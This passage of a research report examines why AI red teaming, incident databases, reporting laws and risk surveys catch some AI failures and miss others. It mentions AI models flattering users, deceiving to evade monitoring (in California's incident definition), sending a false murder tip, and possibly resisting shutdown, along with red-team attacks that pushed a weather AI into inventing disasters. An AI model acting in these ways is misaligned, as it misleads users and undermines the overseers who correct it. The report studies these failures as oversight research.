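It was sometimes unclear what counted as a failure. One test instructed the models to speak only in poems, then presented a user whose friend seemed to have a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test scored this as a failure to follow instructions, but OpenAI says it should count as a success. In another test, a landlord who wanted to avoid renting to families and disabled people asked how to sound professional while obeying the law. Sonnet 4 refused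 to help with discrimination, and the automated grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to every tenant, and the grader failed it. OpenAI considered the failing grade a mistake, although a reviewer worried about giving discrimination a polite cover might find the grade more reasonable.

Claude also resisted some requests that OpenAI had translated into languages such as Guarani, apparently because it didn't understand them. This would make its defences look stronger than they were, and its score might fall as it learned more Guarani.

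The exchange turned up fewer new failures than the strong claim about threat models predicts. OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, such as sycophancy and misuse, and it lists no new kind of failure among its lessons. OpenAI has an interest in saying so. The two companies also employ similar researchers who read each other's work, so their tests may share blind spots. For example, neither company's tests could show whether ChatGPT users were slowly losing touch with their friends.

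### Pressure inside the organisation

An organisation can also choose a narrow test because a broader one would cause trouble. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, mostly for technology companies and universities. Eleven said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. A serious finding at that stage requires expensive changes, so managers have a reason to resist it.

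One interviewee had tested weather prediction software. His team managed to pause the sensors connected to the AI system and generate reports of invented disasters. Managers did not recognise this as a failure at first and thought the reports might make good promotional material for social media. Once they understood that the architecture itself was vulnerable, they angrily ordered the testers to stop, because they wanted the defending team to win. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

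Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance, and it is much cruder than what OpenAI described in its account of GPT-4o. They distinguish it from inertia, in which familiarity narrows the search. One researcher said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in the training and become less creative. By contrast, an outside expert's manager told him to avoid any attack already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed it. That could easily leave an old vulnerability untested.

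The third pattern is doing just enough to satisfy regulators. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a share of a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer explained that the company was content to have the second-worst compliance in its industry, since that would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

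In these examples, the frame and the organisation can both help explain why tests missed failures. A keyword list is a threat model that limits what testers notice, and the company has a commercial reason to keep it short. Training testers to imagine more kinds of harm would help where the problem is inertia, but it would achieve little at a company that prefers not to know about them.

The study can't show how common these problems are. The interviewees were young, with an average age of 26, and more than half had under a year's experience, so they may not have known why managers made certain decisions. Companies elsewhere may also behave differently. But the interviewees' stories are a reason for caution about the better-known cases, most of which rely on what a developer chose to publish. A company can admit fairly easily that it failed to think of something, but it is less likely to report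 that a manager told the testers to lose. Public accounts therefore probably overstate how often developers failed to think of a problem and understate how often they ignored evidence of one.

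## Which failures reach the incident databases?

A failure that developers' tests miss may still harm people once the system is in use. Several public databases are meant to record such events, and regulators and researchers consult these databases to decide which risks deserve attention. If the databases mostly contain harms that journalists and editors already knew to look for, the records will tend to confirm existing threat models.

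### Six filters

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database:

- Detection: the harm occurs and someone could detect it.
- Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
- Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
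- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The chances of passing each of the six filters multiply, as they do for the five steps to noticing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one kind of incident has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and another kind has a 50 percent chance. Then 53 percent of the first kind would reach the database, but only 1.6 percent of the second. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 of the first for every one of the second. Removing one filter for the second kind would only raise the percentage that reaches the database from 1.6 to 3.1.

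Threat models probably matter most for attribution and scope. Someone refused a loan has to suspect that a program made the decision before complaining about the program, and the database's editors have to agree that the refusal is a harm they collect. Detection depends partly on what a company's monitors look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Disclosure depends more on incentives than on threat models, since a company can understand a failure and still not disclose it.

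Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include incidents that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, such as an American chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral, especially if the victims speak English and can draw attention to what happened. They expect slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote communities to go unrecorded. For example, a credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English might penalise residents of certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. Algorithmic bias that ends in a lawsuit is more likely to be recorded than these slow harms, but less likely than the sudden, dramatic incidents.

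This ranking is a judgement, because nobody knows what share of each kind of failure reaches the databases. Working that out would require a list of the incidents that never reached them. The credit-scoring case has to be hypothetical, since any real case that researchers could name would already have passed several of the filters.

### Two databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are among the best-known collections. The sizes in the table come from Mengesha and colleagues (2026).

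| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of several listed harms. Events that could plausibly lead to an incident are "hazards" |
| Source | Submissions from contributors, mostly news articles | Groups of related articles from a news platform |
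| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Typical counting problem | Several related events under one title | One event split into several entries |

The OECD monitor lists over six times as many incidents, but not necessarily six times as many events. Its software may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. A death and the lawsuit that follows months later could become two incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about general patterns and possible vulnerabilities.

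Automatic classification can also stretch the definition of harm. When the chatbot Grok sent users gibberish in August 2026, the monitor's software labelled the malfunction an incident. According to the AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), confusion and disrupted service counted as harm to "communities/users". The OECD's definition mentions harm to communities but not confused users. A customer who spends four minutes shouting at an AI phone system suffers something similar, but such calls rarely make the news.

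The AI Incident Database has human editors, and its record depends heavily on a few people's interests and free time. By the time of Mengesha's paper, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had reported about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024.

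In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one prolific contributor says they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues also found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect the number reflects the choices of a small team of editors, who submitted many of the reports. If so, the team usefully documented one product, but a reader could easily conclude that ShotSpotter fails more often than products nobody was following.

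Both databases also reflect the biases of press coverage. Richards and colleagues note that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, that nearly all the articles in the AI Incident Database are in English, and that harms nobody has yet described clearly are likely to be missing. Agarwal and Nene found that in a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, 47 percent of incidents were listed under the United States alone and 21 percent concerned media, entertainment, sports and the arts. They consider telecommunications and electricity underrepresented, but acknowledge that AI incidents may be rarer there.

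Structural harms are difficult to record as incidents even when the press reports them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database's editors could not tell when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and they could have recorded one incident or one for each family. They recorded one, so anyone who counts entries gives the whole scandal the same weight as a chatbot's offensive remark. The editors also accept harms to society that nobody can observe in any one person, but they find these the hardest to analyse and compare.

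Mandatory reporting can produce a very different count. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 such incidents for 2025, mostly property damage. Some crashes may have more than one report, but that one-year total is still about 70 percent of the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had collected for all kinds of AI since it began.

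### Counting conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the databases to count the conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, so the count was two. It had 12 matching entries for 2025, and the count was between 10,014 and 110,025.

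Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, and three described safety tests in which a chatbot gave a bad response. The other three were composite reports, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. One was based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. The other two account for nearly all of the increase. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

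Much of the jump therefore reflects what people chose to publish. OpenAI released its estimate in October 2025, after families and journalists had exposed a failure that its tests had missed. As of May 2026, there were no comparable figures for Google's Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Ranking companies by this count would make OpenAI look far more dangerous than a competitor that had published nothing. A company that anticipates such rankings has a reason to keep its figures private.

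The range is also unreliable. A language model estimated the harm in each entry, by default from little more than its title and description. Mengesha and colleagues found that the model agreed with human raters on which entries matched about as well as two people agree with each other, but they published no such figures for its estimates of harm. OpenAI's statement also arguably doesn't belong in the count, because it was about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, not about replies that failed them.

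The OECD monitor, by contrast, had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum. They estimated the total by combining OpenAI's published rates with data on how many people use chatbots, and got about 2.4 million failed conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. If that is right, the AI Incident Database recorded one in 1.2 million of the failed conversations in 2024. The estimate is probably too high, because they took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations and applied it to all conversations about suicide or self-harm. They also assumed that other chatbots are like ChatGPT. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the database would have recorded only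 one in 12,000.

The trend in database entries is also misleading. Entries rose sixfold, but by the same estimates, failed conversations grew by a factor of 1.7, while conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The average conversation may therefore have become safer, even though total harm increased. A regulator who saw only the number of entries could not distinguish the change in risk per conversation from the change in total harm.

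### One chatbot, three classifications

Once an incident is in a database, editors or software sort it into categories, and each set of categories emphasises something different. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these taxonomies:

- Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) records what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically.
- CSET's taxonomy records the harm, and separates tangible harms such as injuries from intangible ones.
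- MIT's taxonomies record the type of risk, and also whether a person or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional and when it arose.

In December 2020 a Korean chatbot called Luda made bigoted remarks about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* includes an MIT classification that software assigned: "exposure to toxic content", caused unintentionally by an AI. CSET's classification includes an intangible harm. Another page titled *Incident 106*, on a test copy of the database's website, lists six technical failures under GMF, including "distributional bias", which roughly means the system's data was skewed.

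Luda was labeled "distributional bias" because GMF classifies failures by technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor introduced GMF in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). They had specialists in machine learning and AI safety apply the first labels, which they said were made from the perspective of machine learning engineers, and they planned to add other perspectives later, such as philosophy and governance. The label for Luda may well be accurate, but it will lead a developer to think about repairing the data, while someone concerned with the company's conduct might ask why it released the chatbot in that state.

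In one respect, though, the technical taxonomy was broader. About 400 people sued Luda's developer, Scatter Lab, over their personal information, and South Korea's data protection regulator fined the company for privacy violations. GMF's labels cover these problems with "unauthorized data" and "inadequate anonymization". MIT's label, which describes the type of harm, covers only the offensive remarks, so someone searching MIT's privacy category would not find Luda.

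An outsider who assigns a technical cause often has to guess. After classifying 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor had marked just over half of their labels as "potential" instead of "known". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases usually lack sensitive information, such as an AI agent's written reasoning, that may be needed to find out why the agent failed. Even having that information doesn't always establish the cause. After the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have" combined to cause the problem.

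Developers rarely supply the missing details. In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, but 97 percent did not meet the editors' definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or others who weren't responsible for the system. In the few official responses, companies promised to learn from the incident but did not say what they had learned. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents, also found that failures in companies' internal processes were missing or underrepresented because companies and governments seldom disclose them.

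Many incidents involve no technical failure. A deepfake program used for a scam may work exactly as its developer intended. In one version of the AI Incident Database, 416 incidents were classified under MIT's taxonomy as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 incidents and traced most of them to how people used the systems, although the harm usually fell on someone other than the user. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that GMF suits neither deliberate misuse nor harm to society, and suggest that editors need not apply it to such cases. That is sensible for a specialised taxonomy, but anyone who uses GMF to study AI failures will see mainly technical ones.

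Using several taxonomies at once would reduce this problem, and Sidhu and colleagues see the variety of taxonomies as an advantage because each answers a different question. However, nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database. In 2024, the database held over 750 incidents, of which 214 had a CSET classification and 188 had a GMF one.

### What the law counts

Laws that require companies to report failures could reveal some of what the databases miss, but each law has its own definition of a reportable incident. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main laws as they stood in mid-2026.

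Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act doesn't require companies to report near misses. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and any other serious incident within 15. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report.

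California's SB 53 applies to a handful of frontier developers. Its "critical safety incidents" are also of four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

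California's definition of a reportable incident excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The state gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

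California's list is a threat model written into law, concerned with stolen models, catastrophes and systems that escape control. Unusually, the fourth item can apply before anyone is hurt. But none of the four items seems to cover the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, or a chatbot whose users gradually lose touch with their friends.

The European definition is broader. Its clause on fundamental rights could cover a credit-scoring model that discriminates, but someone would still have to notice the pattern and trace it to the model. The European Commission's reporting template might not help, since its questions about who was affected focus on users, and the user of a credit-scoring model is the bank, not the rejected applicant. The OECD's proposed template covers a wider range of groups, including children and trade unions.

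Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can add up to severe harm. This would give regulators far more reports to read. Mandatory reports may also never reach the public databases. EU law does not require authorities to combine or publish them, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure.

### What hospitals missed

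Hospitals have relied on voluntary reports for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers can check those reports against patients' records. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) did this for 795 patients at three American hospitals, comparing three ways of finding adverse events (injuries to which medical care contributed).

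The first method was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. The second was a set of official safety indicators, which software calculates from the codes assigned when patients leave hospital. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search a patient's record for signs of trouble, such as an antidote or an abnormal test result. The reviewers investigate each sign, and a doctor checks their conclusions. The table's breakdown by severity comes from amednews (2011).

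| Harm to the patient | Record review | Safety indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for about 1 percent of the total and none of the deaths, although all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. The paper's total of 393 events is exactly the sum of the three methods' counts. Either no two methods found the same event or the researchers counted some events more than once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A fuller review at one hospital gave a similar result: record review identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the safety indicators identified 5.8 percent and voluntary reports identified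 none.

Threat models can't explain all of this gap. Every event the reviewers found had left a trace in a patient's record, so staff had often seen and written down at least part of what happened. Of the six filters, these events had passed recording but failed at attribution or disclosure. Some staff may have regarded an injury as a normal complication, while others may have recognised a mistake and not reported it. The study can't separate these two explanations, but a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

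Many AI companies keep logs of what their systems did and could review them in a similar way. The signs they searched for would still reflect a threat model, so they could miss other failures, just as a reviewer who looks for antidotes will not find an injury that nobody treated. Outsiders can't do this with the public databases, which contain news articles instead of logs.

Different reporting systems also reveal different problems. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety*, sorted incidents from five sources at one institution into the same 23 categories and found little overlap between the sources. Staff incident reports highlighted mislabelled specimens and other identification errors. Executives who toured the wards heard about equipment and supplies. Patients' complaints often concerned poor communication.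 Malpractice claims often did too, but their most common problem was clinical judgement.

The people who reported also differed. Doctors supplied half of the reports to the risk management department but only 2.5 percent of the staff incident reports, which came mainly from nurses. Timing may explain part of the low overlap. According to a 2010 summary by CRICO, the malpractice claims covered 1996 to 2006, while the other data came from a 22-month period at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

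Sources can also disagree about the same event. *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports, found that patients often gave a different account of why something had gone wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *The elephant of patient safety* summarises a commentary on 18 sources of hospital safety data, which concluded that nobody should rely on just one.

The two AI databases are a poor substitute for such a range of sources. Mengesha and colleagues think they draw largely on the same news coverage, so an incident missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Overlap between them is therefore weak evidence that they have found most incidents, and their shared coverage makes it harder to estimate how many both missed.

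## Why do overseers worry about different things?

Testers, database editors and legislators choose to look for different harms. Their jobs explain part of this, but people with the same job disagree too. Social scientists have studied such disagreements since the 1970s, mostly about hazards like nuclear power and pollution. One of their two main theories focuses on the danger and the feelings it arouses, and the other on the kind of society a person wants.

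### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the psychometric approach, researchers ask people how risky various hazards are and what qualities each has, such as whether people choose to run the risk, how well they understand it and how many it could kill at once. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarizes the main results. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and they are uneasy about those that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. They give especially high risk ratings to the hazards they dread, while experts' ratings follow the expected number of deaths per year much more closely. By this account, it should be easier to worry about an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon than about one that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong medical advice.

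Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, attributes much of the theory's apparent success to a "statistical illusion". Its supporters averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns, which removes most of the disagreement between people. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he calculates that the theory explains only about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk.

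An invented example shows how much averaging can increase the share of variance a theory explains. Suppose each rating has one part that depends on the hazard, with a variance of 1, and another that depends on the person, with a variance of 4. A theory that fully explains only the first part accounts for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the variance in individual ratings. If researchers first average the ratings of 100 people, the variance of the personal part shrinks to 4/100, and the same theory accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.04), or 96 percent, of the variance in the averages.

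Differences between individuals matter most for overseers, because we want to explain why two reviewers of the same chatbot worry about different things. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the psychometric approach on this point, reporting that its usual factors explain individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

### Dangers that suit a worldview

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a cultural theory of risk in 1982. Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that the theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves, and "grid" is how far rank and role determine what each person may do. According to the theory, people notice dangers when acknowledging them supports the way of life they prefer.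 Someone who values free enterprise tends to doubt that a factory is poisoning a river, because accepting the claim would invite regulation. An egalitarian who already dislikes big business finds the same claim easy to accept.

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that each way of life "shuts out perception of some dangers and highlights others". This is close to the strong claim about threat models, that overseers find no failures outside the threat models they hold.

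The evidence supports a much weaker link between worldviews and worries. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's student, wrote questionnaires to measure the worldviews and found that people's scores correlated with their concerns about society. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's questions to 141 members of a church organisation in California and found much the same pattern. Egalitarians worried more about racial injustice (a correlation of 0.59) and individualists worried less (−0.41). Egalitarians worried less about a foreign attack on the United States, and individualists worried more. But when Sjöberg averaged over all the concerns and risks, the worldviews explained very little.

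| What Sjöberg used to predict the ratings | Variance explained, 36 social concerns | Variance explained, 51 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and how highly the person rated everything else | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All of the third row plus Dake's scales | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Earlier studies, mainly European, had put the figure at about 5 percent. Sjöberg concludes that cultural theory is simply wrong. That seems too harsh, because 9.3 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 and the pattern reappeared about 15 years after Dake's surveys. But if a worldview explains 3 percent of the variance in risk ratings, it does little to keep people from noticing risks.

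Kahan blames some of the weak results on the questionnaires. Dake measured each worldview separately, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory makes no definite prediction. Kahan's approach, cultural cognition, places everyone on two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one from individualism to communitarianism. These scales are more consistent than Dake's, and Sjöberg did not test them. However, Sjöberg estimated that correcting for the unreliability of Dake's scales would raise the European figure only from 5 to 7 percent.

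The third row of the table, which may be more useful to anyone who manages reviewers, shows that the best predictor of how someone rated a risk was how highly they rated other risks. This is partly because some people habitually use the top of the scale, but it also suggests that two AI reviewers may differ less in which failures worry them than in how readily they call anything a failure.

### Surveys about AI

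Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the psychometric approach to AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each of the 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 15 of them, chosen at random. Experts generally considered the scenarios likelier, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value. The two groups had similar views on AI that makes medical diagnoses, but not on AI that decides legal cases.

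In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 large-scale risks. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, especially for misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. Yet the two groups ranked the broad types of risk similarly. Both considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical risks. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how high to score risks in general, as it was among Sjöberg's churchgoers. The experts may not be typical, because the researchers had to email 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers to recruit 120.

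Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as a potential agent that might resist. Field suspected that the first group didn't know the arguments. Of all the participants, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. Participants who knew the concept better were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks.

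The link between unfamiliarity and low concern, which Field calls strong, was a correlation of only −0.23. Familiarity therefore explained about 5 percent of the variance, no more than the cultural scales did in Europe. People can have the idea without knowing the terms, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the theory that ignorance is the main obstacle.

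The safety researchers in Field's sample were far more worried than the academics and engineers, but the sample included at most about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field's questions were also mostly about advanced AI and catastrophic risks, so the survey can't show how experts rank those risks against other harms.

### What risk specialists put first

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk was chosen by more than about a quarter of the experts.

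| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent of the picks, and even the most common choice received only about twice that. A company that hired five of these professional AI risk researchers could get five quite different testing plans.

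The experts also rated how severe each risk would be over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity. This may be partly because experts could choose any three concerns but rated severity only in fields they knew. The ranks may also exaggerate the difference, since the five highest severity scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

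The severity scale may be another reason. It covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss and privacy, but had no separate area for psychological harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the worst levels of a security disaster than of gradual social change. An expert who fears that people will slowly stop thinking for themselves would struggle to express this as deaths or financial loss.

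The welfare of AI systems is a clearer case. It was one of the 24 risks, but the scale did not include harm to an AI. Experts were unsure how to answer, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures. They warn that the low ratings do not show that experts considered the risk unimportant. A questionnaire can thus limit what experts report, much as a reporting form limits what companies disclose.

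### Two research communities

Researchers who share a concern often work together, which could turn modest differences between individuals into large ones between groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two such communities. AI safety researchers tend to blame failures on badly specified goals and attack models to find catastrophic failures. AI ethics researchers tend to blame social systems that reproduce old inequalities, and they audit products for bias. In this report's terms, safety research mostly uses the technical frame, while ethics research also uses the structural one a good deal.

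Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keywords. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if two communities of equal size mixed freely. Among pairs with one author from each community, 16.9 percent were connected by five or fewer steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the community labels at random.

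The divide is real but less sharp than the 83 percent figure makes it seem. Just over half of the authors in the network matched keywords from both fields, though a single term was enough to count. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, and they consider the connection fragile. But the share was still 53 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing many papers.

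Co-authorship also leaves out other kinds of contact, since a safety researcher may read every major paper on bias without writing one. But the network does suggest that few teams will include both kinds of researcher when they decide what to test.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Safety researchers and engineers sometimes object that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a model. Ethicists often argue that talk of human extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the ethicists' argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present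 harms as a result.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as an existential risk draws people's attention away from its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several kinds of risk.

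The stories about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

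This is good evidence against distraction among members of the public who read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about organisations, because a survey participant can rate their worry about both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, while a red team with only a week for testing may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare an organisation's budgets and test plans from before and after it took up the subject of extinction.

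### From worrying to finding

These surveys measure concern. None of them asked anyone to test an AI system or read a transcript, so they don't show that concern determines what an overseer finds.

Some cases described earlier support the idea that worrying about a failure helps people notice it. Buolamwini and Gebru cared about how software treats darker-skinned women, and they designed the test that exposed the errors. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, even though its staff were already discussing the problem. Concern does little unless somebody turns it into a test and has the authority to act on the result.

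The experiments on attention and on raters' backgrounds come closer, but they didn't measure what people worry about. Radiologists who missed a breast mass while looking for lung nodules were presumably as worried about breast cancer as their colleagues, but had a narrower task. The studies of chatbot safety ratings recorded age, ethnicity or group membership, which are at most proxies for a person's worries.

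If worldview affects what reviewers find only through their concerns, its effect on any one reviewer is probably small. Suppose worldview correlates at 0.3 with concern, as in Sjöberg's better results, and concern correlates at 0.3 with what the reviewer finds, which is a guess. Multiplying the two gives a correlation of 0.09, so worldview would explain less than 1 percent of the variance in findings.

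Organisations could turn small differences in concern into much larger differences in what testers look for. A head of testing who is slightly more worried about cyberattacks than about loneliness may put cyberattacks on the test plan and leave loneliness off, and twenty testers will then follow that plan. Hiring people who share the head's concerns could have the same effect. Surveys of individuals would not detect either process.

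Researchers could test whether reviewers' concerns affect which failures they find. They would ask reviewers about their concerns, wait a few weeks, then give everyone the same chatbot with planted failures and let them choose how to spend their time. If concerns matter, the earlier answers should predict which failures each reviewer reports. A second group could do the same work from a fixed checklist. If concerns didn't predict the failures that group reported, they would be affecting where people look more than what they recognise.

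### Bias or specialisation?

Even if overseers find the failures they worry about, that may be sensible. Someone who has studied malware for ten years should probably look for malware, but it is hard to tell such expertise from prejudice.

Comparing accuracy would be one way to tell whether experts or the public judge risks better. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had checked both groups' estimates against actual death rates. The experts did better in that study, but there were only 15 of them, from mixed fields. For most AI risks there are no death rates to check, and Gruetzemacher's team could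 not say whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

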